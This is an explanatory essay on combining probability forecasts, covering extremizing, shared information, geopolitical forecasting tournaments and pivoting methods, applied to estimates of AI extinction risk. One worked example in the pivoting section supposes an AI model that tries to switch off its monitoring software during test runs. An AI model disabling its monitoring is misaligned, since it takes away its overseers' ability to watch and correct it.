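On 123 geopolitical questions that 44 superforecasters had answered, the revealed aggregator had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.132 for the arithmetic mean and 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds. The improvement is modest, and the paper presents it as a demonstration rather than a full test. The model also uses a starting probability of 50%, which is a poor fit for human extinction.

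### Why a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved a more general result that doesn't assume normal distributions. If every forecaster is calibrated, any weighted average that gives positive weight to at least two forecasters who sometimes disagree is suboptimal. It is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate. Ranjan and Gneiting had proved a version of this theorem for probabilities, and Satopää and Ungar extended it to forecasts of any quantity, such as economic growth.

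The basket with one fair and one two-headed coin shows how this happens. Two calibrated people each see a different flip of a coin drawn from it and estimate the chance that it is two-headed. If both see heads, each says 67%, so their average is 67%, but the right answer given both flips is 80%. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, they say 67% and 0%, which average to 33%, but the coin can't be two-headed. Both averages are too close to the starting 50%.

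The proof compares how much forecasts vary from one question to the next. A calibrated forecaster with no information gives the base rate every time, and more information makes calibrated forecasts vary more. So forecasts that combine a group's information should vary at least as much as those of its most variable member. Averaging reduces variation, so it can't combine the group's information fully unless it relies entirely on one person who already knows everything useful the others know.

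*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* found that, under mild conditions, the average is similarly inefficient when random errors centred on zero distort the forecasts.

Satopää and Ungar then simulated five forecasters who each held between 12% and 20% of the available information. With no overlap, the best factor for extremizing their weighted average was 5.0, which is also the effective number of judges when all five are independent. With high overlap, it fell to 1.3. In that case, the least informed forecaster knew only what all five shared. The best possible aggregate added the other four forecasts and subtracted three times that person's forecast, so the shared evidence counted only once. Its average squared error was 0.68, compared with 0.78 for the extremized average, because extremizing cannot subtract one forecaster's estimate from the others.

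An outsider who knows all the public evidence and nothing else could provide a baseline for combining insiders' estimates of AI risk. Suppose the outsider says 5%, and two insiders with the same starting probability each say 10% after adding independent private evidence. Multiplying the insiders' odds and dividing by the outsider's gives odds of 1/9 × 1/9 × 19 = 0.23, or a probability of 19%. The original starting probability isn't needed because the outsider's estimate already includes it.

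The theorem assumes that forecasters are calibrated and share one model of how the evidence relates to the event, including the same starting probability. People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI don't clearly meet either condition. When they disagree because they use different models, the theorem gives no reason to extremize their combined estimate.

### Random error and incomplete knowledge

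Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explained underconfidence with fewer assumptions about the forecasters. One cause is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 5%. One forecaster gives exactly that, another makes the odds nine times too high, and a third makes them nine times too low. Their answers are 5%, 32% and 0.6%, and the arithmetic mean is about 13%. The high error moves the mean much more than the low one because there is little room between 5% and zero. If the best estimate were 95%, the same errors would pull the mean below it. They don't affect the median or, arguably, the geometric mean of odds.

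The other cause is that people allow for their own ignorance. A person who has seen a small part of the evidence is right to stop at 60%. If ten people start at 50% and each reach 60% on independent evidence, someone who knew all of it would be at 98%. Each of the ten is as confident as they should be given what they know, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 60%, which is too low for the combined evidence. Any correction that the median still needs is therefore evidence of knowledge that individuals lack, rather than of errors compressed at the ends of the scale.

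One function can approximately correct both problems:

extremized p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ].

Extremizing multiplies the log-odds of the pooled forecast by a factor a, so with a = 2 a pooled 60% becomes 69%. The mean and the median need different values of a. Researchers usually fit these values to past questions, as they did in the geopolitical tournaments.

For a rare event, the two causes can require opposite corrections. Random error makes the arithmetic mean of small risks too high, so the correction should lower it. Incomplete knowledge keeps the estimate too close to the starting probability, so if people began at 0.5% and moved up to 5%, the correction should raise the estimate above 5%. When a is greater than 1, the function above lowers any probability that is under 50%, so it can correct the random error but would worsen the error from incomplete knowledge.

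Neither correction removes a bias that everyone shares, and extremizing amplifies that bias along with the evidence. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates bias from noise and information when comparing methods of combining forecasts. Suppose the ten insiders' evidence really has a likelihood ratio of 2, but their company's culture leads them all to read it as 3. Each then says 25% instead of 18%, an error of 7 percentage points. At r = 0.5, the overlap formula gives 45% instead of 28%, an error of 17 points.

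### The reference point decides the direction

The overlap formula moves the group's estimate away from its starting probability, while the function with the exponent a moves it away from 50%. Their results match when the starting probability is 50% but can differ greatly otherwise.

Suppose a group starts at 0.5% and its pooled forecast is 5%, which are log-odds of −5.3 and −2.9. Doubling the pooled forecast's distance from 50% gives log-odds of −5.9, or 0.3%. Doubling its distance from the starting probability gives −0.6, or about 36%. The two results differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although the forecasts and the amount of extremizing are the same.

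Only the 36% figure makes sense as a way of adding up evidence. Moving from 0.5% to 5% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, and doubling that distance treats the group as having two independent pieces of such evidence. A result of 0.3% would mean that alarming evidence had made the group less worried.

The table keeps the pooled answer at 5%, doubles its log-odds distance from various starting probabilities, and shows how the result changes.

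| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio behind the pooled 5% | Result of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5 | 36% |
| 1% | 5.2 | 22% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

Satopää and Ungar describe a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give tomorrow an average 30% chance of rain, they have seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the figure. Moving it towards 0%, the nearer end of the scale, would bring it closer to the 20% that someone with no evidence about tomorrow would forecast.

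*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, proposed pushing the group's forecast away from the historical average log-odds of similar questions instead of away from 50%. It also warned that researchers can tune the extremizing factor, so a good score on past questions may partly reflect the tuning. A historical average is easy to find for rain and roughly available for geopolitical questions. AI extinction has no such average, so choosing a reference point requires a judgment about the risk itself.

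Forecasters who start from different probabilities have no common reference point. A listener can still use the overlap formula if each forecaster states both a starting and a final probability. The listener subtracts each forecaster's starting log-odds from their final log-odds to get that forecaster's log likelihood ratio, then combines the log likelihood ratios and adds the result to the listener's own starting log-odds.

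### When the average should move back

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing an average as moving it further from the base rate in the direction it already lies. Any other adjustment is anti-extremizing. By this definition, a 40% forecast of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, is more extreme than a 30% forecast.

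Some evidence is known to everyone, including the listener, some is shared only among the experts, and some is private to each expert. Evidence that everyone knows belongs in the starting probability. With k experts, the listener must subtract k−1 surplus copies of it, and this subtraction usually makes the combined answer more extreme than the average. If the experts are equally informed and their information correlates at ρ, each expert's transformed forecast gets a weight of 1/[1+(k−1)ρ], as in the overlap formula. The starting probability's weight brings the total to 1, so it is negative when there are at least two experts and ρ is below 1. For two experts with ρ = 0.75, the weights are 0.57 for each expert and −0.14 for the starting probability.

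Evidence that the experts share without the listener's knowledge has the opposite effect. In one of the paper's examples, two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default on a loan. Both start by treating every default rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so their starting probability is 50%. Each has seen two past loans. An analyst who saw two defaults says 75%, and one who saw one default says 50%.

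Suppose one analyst says 75% and the other says 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If each looked at two loans and they had none in common, three of the four borrowers defaulted and the right answer is 67%, so the listener should extremize. Now suppose they had one loan in common. The first analyst saw only defaults, so the shared loan must have been a default, and the second analyst's other borrower must have repaid. Two of the three borrowers therefore defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The listener should move the average back towards 50%, because the analysts saw three loans between them rather than four.

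If both analysts say 75%, the combined answer is 83% if they saw four different loans and 80% if they had one loan in common. Overlap reduces the extremizing when the experts agree and can reverse it when they disagree. Lichtendahl and colleagues found cases in their model with normal distributions that called for anti-extremizing even without shared information, and more such cases when information was shared.

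The preprint tested the method on about a million American home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. It combined the forecasts of three statistical models, and the authors concluded that their ensembles may be more accurate than several leading methods. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the ensembles anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. That range can't be carried over directly to people judging AI, because the forecasters in the preprint's tests were models trained on the same records, with thousands of outcomes to learn from. Still, the range makes it hard to defend a rule of always extremizing.

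Anti-extremizing was much more common when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, which is called bracketing. Suppose two people start at a 1% risk of AI extinction, and the first ends at 0.1% while the second ends at 10%. The first person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1/10, and the second's has a ratio of 11. If the evidence is independent, it almost cancels, and the combined probability is 1.1%. The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts is 5%, which makes the evidence look alarming overall.

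## Did extremizing work in geopolitical forecasting tournaments?

Extremizing owes much of its reputation to a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament, supported five university-based groups and scored them on how accurately they forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year, and its method for combining forecasts ended with an extremizing step. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counted over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

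The project also trained its forecasters, put them in teams, picked the best and gave some people's answers more weight, so its victory doesn't prove that extremizing works. The useful evidence comes from studies that tried to separate the effects of these methods.

### Forecasting alone, in teams and in markets

A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) analysed 199 questions from the tournament's first two years. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time. IARPA averaged Brier scores over all the days a question was open, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

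The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They received $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. The project randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing how others had answered, to discuss questions in an online team, or to trade in a prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the group's probability. Some people in each setting also received about 45 minutes of training in methods such as starting from base rates.

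At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and offered them places in elite teams. In the second year, 60 superforecasters worked in five teams of 12. The table gives the average Brier score of individual members of each group that year, on questions that were open for at least a month. The published scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, so the table shows half of each to match the scale used so far.

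| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Answering 50% to every yes/no question earns a score of 0.25, and untrained people working alone began only slightly better than that. Superforecasters were more accurate in the first week of a question than those people were in the last. Luck can't explain much of this lead, because the superforecasters were chosen for their results on the previous year's questions and did not fall back towards the average. But they also worked in elite teams, so we can't tell from the table how much selection and teamwork each contributed.

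Training had a smaller, lasting effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across the four years.

Whether markets or teams did better depended on how researchers combined the teams' forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of forecasts in both seasons it studied. Team forecasts were more accurate than the markets once the researchers weighted them by past performance, gave less weight to old ones and adjusted them for over- or underconfidence. The teams' lead was largest early on, in questions that stayed open for a long time.

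### The winning recipe

The project's algorithm gave more weight to people who had been accurate before or who put in more effort, such as by updating often. It also discounted older forecasts. It then took the geometric mean of odds and raised the result to a power a, estimated from questions that had already resolved:

final odds = (o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ)^a.

Suppose a forecaster with a strong record says 80% today, a second says 70%, and a third said 60% last week and hasn't updated since. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled probability is 74%, compared with 71% for equal weights. Extremizing with a power of a = 2 then raises it to 89%. Extremizing changes the forecast much more than weighting does, so it can improve or worsen it the most. The power can also be less than 1, which moves the forecast back towards 50%.

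*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) described a first-year version of the method that extremized a weighted arithmetic mean instead, with the factor *a* between 3 and 4. This drastic correction turns a mean of 70% into 93% or 97%. Part of it only offsets random errors, which pull the arithmetic mean toward 50%, so the same factor would be too strong for a geometric mean of odds.

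Ungar and colleagues attributed the rest to forecasters giving less extreme probabilities because of "personal uncertainty", meaning things that a forecaster doesn't know but somebody else does. Personal uncertainty is low for exchange rates, where experts do little better than an ordinary reader of the Wall Street Journal, and high for a rigged election in an obscure country, where someone already knows the result. In AI, if a company already knows that its unreleased model has passed some test, outsiders' forecasts about that test contain a lot of personal uncertainty, whereas perhaps nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the 2030s.

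Of the steps that Ungar and colleagues tested, extremizing improved accuracy the most, and weighting people by their scores on intelligence and knowledge tests helped the least. Extremizing worked much better after averaging the forecasts than before, partly because individual answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. A plain median came a close second to the full method, even though it needs no fitting.

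Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, put approximate sizes on the gains:

| Source of the gain | Compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Other research groups | 10% |
| Training | No training | 10% |
| Teams and markets | People working alone | 10% |
| The extremizing algorithm | Unweighted averaging | 35% |

These percentages can't be added together, because each has a different comparison group. The 35% also overstates the gain from extremizing alone. It compares the algorithm with an unweighted average, so it includes any gain from averaging odds instead of probabilities, and perhaps from weighting forecasters and discounting old forecasts.

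The headline results need similar care. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the best algorithms beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the lead as 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The algorithms were also on the right side of 50% on 86% of daily forecasts, which is less impressive than it sounds because most of the events in such tournaments don't happen. In one set of 123 second-year questions, only 23 of the events happened, so someone who called every event unlikely would have been right 81% of the time.

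AI Impacts quotes a claim that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25% or 30%. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that the two sides combined their forecasts differently, and that the project's algorithm does better than a prediction market anyway. Some of the lead therefore came from the method of combining forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the insiders' classified information was worth.

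### One number for underconfidence

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, gave the extremizing step a statistical basis. A logit is another name for log-odds. In their model, each expert sees a muted version of the answer that an ideal forecaster would give:

expert's log-odds = ideal log-odds / a + random error.

Averaging the experts' log-odds cancels the random errors, and multiplying the average by a undoes the muting. If a is 2, a typical expert gives a 75% chance to an event that the ideal forecaster would put at 90%. The researchers tested the method on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used alternatives. They considered it robust against overfitting (fitting a rule to accidents in past data) because it has only one number to estimate.

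The drawback is that one number represents several things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* objected that models of this type treat experts as if they all applied the same procedure to the same data and made many small mistakes. The model doesn't represent who knows what, so a fitted a of 2 could mean that people hold separate pieces of evidence or that they are timid. Extremizing would improve the scores of both groups, but after learning to be bolder, only the group with separate evidence would still have a reason to need it.

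Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar reported in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the project's forecasts needed less extremizing the more expert the forecasters considered themselves. This fits one of the two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, that people make their forecasts less extreme to allow for what they don't know, since experts have less to allow for. It seems harder to reconcile with the theory of overlapping information, which implies that a group's forecasts should be extremized more when the group knows more. The finding and the theory are consistent if people who know a subject well mostly know the same things about it, so that their greater overlap reduces the need for extremizing more than their greater knowledge increases it.

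### Why superforecasters needed so little

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar found that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed very little extremizing or none. They attributed this to how much the team members knew and had already shared with each other.

Satopää and colleagues tested this explanation more directly in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They assembled artificial crowds of ten, mixing people who had worked alone with members of a single team in varying proportions. They compared plain averages with the regularized Bayesian aggregator, which estimates how much of a crowd's disagreement reflects different information and usually extremizes accordingly. The aggregator did well when most of the crowd had worked alone. When nearly everyone came from the same team, it treated their random disagreements as private information and did worse than an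 average on the probit scale, which is very close to a geometric mean of odds.

For superforecasters, no method in that comparison beat the others by a statistically significant margin. Their plain average matched methods that had learned from past results, except close to the resolution date. The researchers inferred that superforecasters had little unshared information and that most of their remaining disagreement was noise, which averaging is well suited to reduce.

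These teams are a useful benchmark for AI estimates. If a panel of AI forecasters has spent months reading one another's arguments, the tournament evidence favours using the panel's average without extremizing it, regardless of which extremizing factor worked for forecasters who hadn't shared evidence.

### Bias, information and noise

That comparison used the bias, information and noise (BIN) model, which splits a forecaster's inaccuracy into three parts. It builds on the Gaussian model of overlapping information, in which an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals is above zero. A forecaster picks up some of these signals along with irrelevant ones, and their sum is Z. Information is the covariance between Z and the true sum, meaning how closely the two move together. Noise is the variance in Z left after subtracting the information, and bias is the average gap between Z and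 the true sum. The forecaster doesn't know about the noise and bias, so they turn Z into a probability with the Gaussian model's formula, as if Z contained only information.

Bias makes forecasts consistently too high or too low. Noise makes them too bold or too timid, depending on how the irrelevant signals relate to the relevant ones. Extra information makes forecasts bolder but keeps them calibrated, so it is the only one of the three that justifies more confidence.

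An earlier study, from 2021, used the model to break down the effects of training, teamwork and selection on individuals. It found that people in teams made less noisy forecasts, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove.

Satopää and colleagues used the model to analyze methods for combining forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people working alone, 30 days before a question resolved, improved their expected Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved the score by about 0.07, but added bias and discarded information worsened it by about 0.02. Averaging on the probit scale avoided nearly all of that loss. Averaging therefore improves a crowd's forecasts by reducing noise, and it does little to combine what different people know.

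The Bayesian aggregator improved all three parts (noise, information and bias), and about half of its gain came from lower noise. When a question was close to resolving, the rest came mostly from merging information, because news was coming out and some forecasters had seen more of it than others. Further from resolution, more of it came from reducing bias, because long-range forecasts were too close to 50% and forecasters had little private knowledge to merge. In 2011, for example, few forecasters had inside information about how the Syrian civil war would end.

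The researchers had worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. If changes are rare, forecasts that stay too close to 50% overestimate their probability, and lowering a 30% forecast corrects the error. That kind of extremizing corrects a bias that forecasters share. It doesn't combine evidence from different forecasters, so it gives no reason to move a long-range AI estimate unless AI forecasters have the same bias.

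In the second year, the only year with suitable comparison groups, prediction markets improved on individual forecasts more than any other method that didn't need past results. Traders had a reason to act on what they knew, which may have brought out knowledge that no formula could recover from a list of probabilities.

### Did the researchers choose the factor with hindsight?

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla objects that researchers can tune an extremizing factor to questions with known answers. This objection applies to the tournament's factors.

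The BIN researchers guarded against this by holding out one question at a time and forecasting it with methods fitted to the others. They tried every combination of three adjustments: favouring recent forecasts, weighting people by accuracy and updating, and recalibrating. Recalibration takes the average on the probit scale, multiplies it by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant. A slope above 1 extremizes the average, and the constant shifts every forecast up or down.

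Recalibration alone performed about as well as any combination of the three adjustments. When the researchers used all three together, recalibration accounted for almost all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the other two accounted for the reduction in noise. So extremizing helped on questions that the researchers had not used to choose the factor.

At long horizons, however, recalibration sometimes added noise, a sign of overfitting, and the problem was worst for untrained teams, which had supplied the least data. The test was also easy, because the held-out question came from the same tournament and the same kind of forecaster as the rest, and some of the questions used for fitting came after it. Passing shows that a factor can carry over from one question about world politics to another, but not that it can carry over to a different subject.

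Sevilla looked for a factor that needed no fitting at all and found one in a 2021 paper by the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. Their rule moves the average away from a baseline:

new log-odds = baseline log-odds + d × (average log-odds − baseline log-odds).

The factor d depends only on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 as the group grows. Sevilla noted that this falls within the range of best-fitting factors from the logit model. In a comment on the post, Neyman explained that 1.73 best limits the damage if, once a method for combining forecasts is chosen, an adversary arranges who knows what to make it fail as badly as possible. The adversary must obey a rule that, roughly, each additional expert adds less than the one before.

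The factor that is safest in the worst case may not be the best in a typical one. The rule about diminishing returns also fails when two people hold clues that mean little separately but a lot together. The proof covers estimates of quantities, so Sevilla went beyond it by applying the result to log-odds. Neyman thought the factor should ultimately come from data, and that people whose forecasts vary less probably share more information and need less extremizing.

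Sevilla tested the rule on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the Brier scores with all forecasts weighted equally and with recent ones weighted more heavily.

| Method | Equal weights | Recent forecasts favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized from 50% with the 2021 factor | 0.126 | 0.111 |
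| The same, extremized from 36% with the 2021 factor | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Extremizing helped in both columns. The factor from theory, 1.73, scored 0.111, the same as the factor of 1.55 that Sevilla had tuned on those questions. The result for 1.73 is better evidence for extremizing than a fitted factor could give, because nobody had chosen that factor to suit Metaculus.

On Metaculus, favouring recent forecasts cut the error score of the geometric mean by 0.014, while extremizing from 50% cut it by only another 0.005. Ungar and colleagues had found that extremizing helped more than favouring recent forecasts in the first year of the geopolitical forecasting tournament, when they were extremizing an arithmetic mean.

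Changing the reference point from 50% to 36%, the share of the 899 questions that resolved "yes", doubled the gain from extremizing. If the group's average is 42%, for example, extremizing from 50% lowers it to 36%, while extremizing from 36% raises it to 47%. The larger gain is what we would expect if forecasters move away from a base rate as they learn. Sevilla acknowledged that using the 36% figure was in a sense cheating, since nobody could know it until the questions had resolved. But the share of Metaculus questions resolving "yes" seemed fairly stable over time, so a forecaster could have estimated it from earlier questions.

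The right extremizing factor may also change over time. If a crowd that has been too timid learns from its scores to be bolder, a factor fitted to its earlier forecasts will make its combined forecast overconfident.

### What made a factor learnable

It takes many resolved questions to justify extremizing. Suppose a crowd's average forecast is 80% on a group of questions, and doubling the log-odds raises it to 94%. This improves the expected Brier score if the events happen more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The researcher therefore has to distinguish a frequency of 80% from one of 87%. With 25 such questions, the standard error of the observed frequency is 8 percentage points, which is too large to tell them apart. With about 130 questions, it falls to 3.5 points, half the gap. Fitting one factor to questions across the whole probability scale makes this easier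 because every question contributes some evidence, but it still takes at least dozens of results.

The tournament asked more than 500 questions, most of which resolved within months, and its forecasters participated long enough for their track records to be informative. Researchers could therefore estimate an extremizing factor without assuming that one learned in one decade would hold in another.

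Rare events are much harder to learn from. If the average forecast is 1%, doubling its log-odds gives 0.01%, and the midpoint between the two is about 0.5%. Among 1,600 such questions, a researcher would expect 16 events if the true frequency is 1% and 8 if it is 0.5%. That difference is barely large enough to tell the two frequencies apart, even if the questions are independent. Geopolitical tournaments rarely needed this precision, because many of their forecasts were in the middle of the scale, where researchers can learn a good deal from a few dozen outcomes.

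Base rates near the middle also made the choice of reference point matter less. In the sample where 19% of events happened, extremizing away from 50% and away from 19% move a forecast in opposite directions only if it lies between those two figures. Most mistakes about the reference point therefore changed how far a forecast moved but not its direction. For AI extinction, if someone's starting probability is 0.1%, nearly every published estimate lies between that and 50%, so the choice of reference point determines which way the estimate moves. The tournament's first-year method, with a = 3, would turn an average estimate of 5% into about 1 in 7,000, using a factor learned from questions about events such as elections and troop withdrawals.

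AI questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will reach a given score on a benchmark, could provide enough results to fit an extremizing factor for AI forecasters. But that factor would reflect how much information those forecasters share about benchmarks. The overlap in evidence between insiders and outsiders who disagree about extinction may be quite different, and no set of resolved questions will show how different.

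## How can overlap be corrected when nobody has measured it?

The overlap formula requires an error correlation, r, that nobody knows for AI risk. Fitting an extremizing factor instead requires resolved questions, and there are none about AI catastrophe. The most direct way around both problems is to ask each person one more question.

### Asking each insider what the other will say

The two insiders both started at 10% and now say 25%. If they read the same memo and each knows the other read it, each expects the other to say 25%.

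Now suppose that each insider found a memo alone and doesn't know what the other has seen. A company comes across such a memo in 60% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and 20% of the others. An insider whose forecast is 25% gives the colleague a 30% chance of having found one too (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%). A colleague with a memo would say 25%, and one without would say about 5%, so the insider expects 11% on average. Both insiders forecast 25% in either case, but each expects the other to say 25% in the first case and 11% in this one.

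Kong (2024) turns this into a rule in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*. The listener doesn't know the starting probability, so they use the average of the two predictions instead. They multiply the two reported odds and divide the result by the odds for that average. This gives 47% for separate memos, close to the correct 50%, and exactly the correct 25% for a shared memo.

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one extra question can help. Suppose three experts estimate the sum of four unknown numbers, each with an expected value of zero. Everyone sees the number 4, and each expert also sees one private number: 1, −2 or 3. Their forecasts are 5, 2 and 7. With many experts, no formula that uses only the forecasts can guarantee a worthwhile improvement on guessing zero. But if the first expert also predicts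 the second's forecast, that prediction is 4, the shared number. Whoever combines the forecasts can then add them, subtract the two extra copies of 4 and get the correct total, 6.

In their general model, one well-chosen question per expert is enough to recover all the evidence. With only d questions for n experts, the lowest achievable worst-case error is 1 − d/n, where 0 means using all the evidence and 1 means ignoring it. Some of these questions would be hard to answer because they ask what one person expects a second to think about a third.

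Both results assume that the experts start from the same probability and know how each other's evidence arises, but people who estimate AI risk don't. An insider who says 25% and expects a colleague to say 5% may have private evidence, or may just know that the colleague is a sceptic. If both insiders say 25% and each wrongly thinks the other is a sceptic who would say 5%, Kong's rule gives 68%, even if they read the same memo.

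### Removing what everybody knows

An older approach is to try to identify the public evidence directly. In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002) combined an information market with a coordination game, in which players gain by giving the same answer as others. Players match others best by relying on what everyone knows, so the game helps reveal the public part of each person's information. A nonlinear formula then adjusts for it.

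If the private evidence is independent, the right adjustment is to divide out the surplus copies of the public odds, as in the earlier example of two insiders and a fully informed outsider. The result becomes more sensitive to errors in the public odds as the group grows, because each surplus copy repeats the error. Suppose ten insiders each say 10%. If the public evidence alone supports 5%, the combined probability is 99%. If it supports 8%, the combined probability is 50%. For AI catastrophe there is no agreed public probability, and people who have read the same papers disagree by much more than three percentage points. A coordination game might not help, because players could settle on 10% as a familiar figure whether or not the public evidence supports it.

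In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many people to get it wrong, so they also predict plenty of yes answers. If the average prediction is 75% yes, then the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular, because 35% choose it when only 25% were predicted to.

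Under the paper's assumptions about how people vote, this rule gives the best answer even when the majority and the most confident voters are wrong. MIT reported that the rule led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

Some people already knew the answers to those questions, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The rule also selects an answer rather than a probability. If all the evidence together supports a 10% risk, the best yes/no answer is "no", just as it would be at 1%.

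### Pivoting away from a shared report

Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* presents pivoting, a method for numerical estimates. Each person gives a forecast and predicts the average of the others' forecasts. The method uses the gap between the two to separate shared from private information.

Suppose four people estimate how often a new AI model tries to switch off its monitoring software. They have all read one report on 30 test runs, and the model tried in three of them. Each person has also watched ten runs that nobody else saw. They have no other evidence, so each person's forecast is the share of the 40 runs they know about in which the model tried. To predict the others' forecasts, each person uses their own forecast as the rate of attempts in the runs they didn't see.

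| Person | Attempts in ten private runs | Forecast | Prediction of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Ben | 2 | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Carla | 4 | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| David | 5 | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Average | 3 | 15.0% | 11.25% |

The four have seen 70 different runs with 15 attempts, so the right answer is 21.4%. Their average of 15% is too low because it counts the report four times.

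Suppose the listener knows that private runs make up a quarter of each person's evidence, w = 1/4. Write f for the average forecast and g for the average prediction of others. Then

shared evidence = (g − w × f) / (1 − w) = (11.25 − 3.75) / 0.75 = 10%

private evidence = (f − (1 − w) × shared evidence) / w = (15 − 7.5) / 0.25 = 30%.

The listener has recovered the report's 10% and the private runs' average of 30% without seeing either. Weighting the first by the 30 shared runs and the second by the 40 private runs gives 21.4%.

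Usually the listener doesn't know w. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, moves the average away from the predictions by the gap between them, which gives 2f − g, or 18.75% here. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction to 3f − 2g, or 22.5%. He proved that, for large crowds in this model, doubling is the strongest correction of this kind that never has a larger expected squared error than the plain average, regardless of what share of the crowd has private evidence or how much evidence they have.

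Rilling's version beat the plain average on all twelve sets of experimental data, which included coin flips, grocery prices, basketball games and general knowledge, and it had the smallest error of any method on eight. In hindsight, the best correction was more than double the gap on nine of the twelve, so even the stronger rule usually corrected too little.

In one version of the coin-flip experiments, everyone saw a shared set of flips and each person also saw a private set. Neutral pivoting cut the average's error by 30%. In another version, the better-informed people all saw the same additional flips, like insiders at one company who have all read the same internal memo. Neutral pivoting cut the error by only 8% in that version, and Rilling's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

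### Weights, quantiles and shared rewards

In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää give each person a separate weight. They look for weights that make the weighted average of people's predictions of others' forecasts match the actual average forecast. A weighted group that predicts its peers well should also predict the outcome well, because both tasks require separating common knowledge from what only some people know. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative, according to RDocumentation's *knowledge_gap*, so the combined forecast can lie outside the range of the individual forecasts.

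R Documentation's *Calculate the Weights that Minimize the Knowledge Gap* gives an example about the Three Gorges Dam, with six estimates that range from 50 to 374 and average 230. The six people expected the others to average only 146. The weighted estimate is 329, compared with 314 for the minimal pivot and 398 for the neutral pivot. All three methods give a result above the simple average, but the largest correction is twice the smallest.

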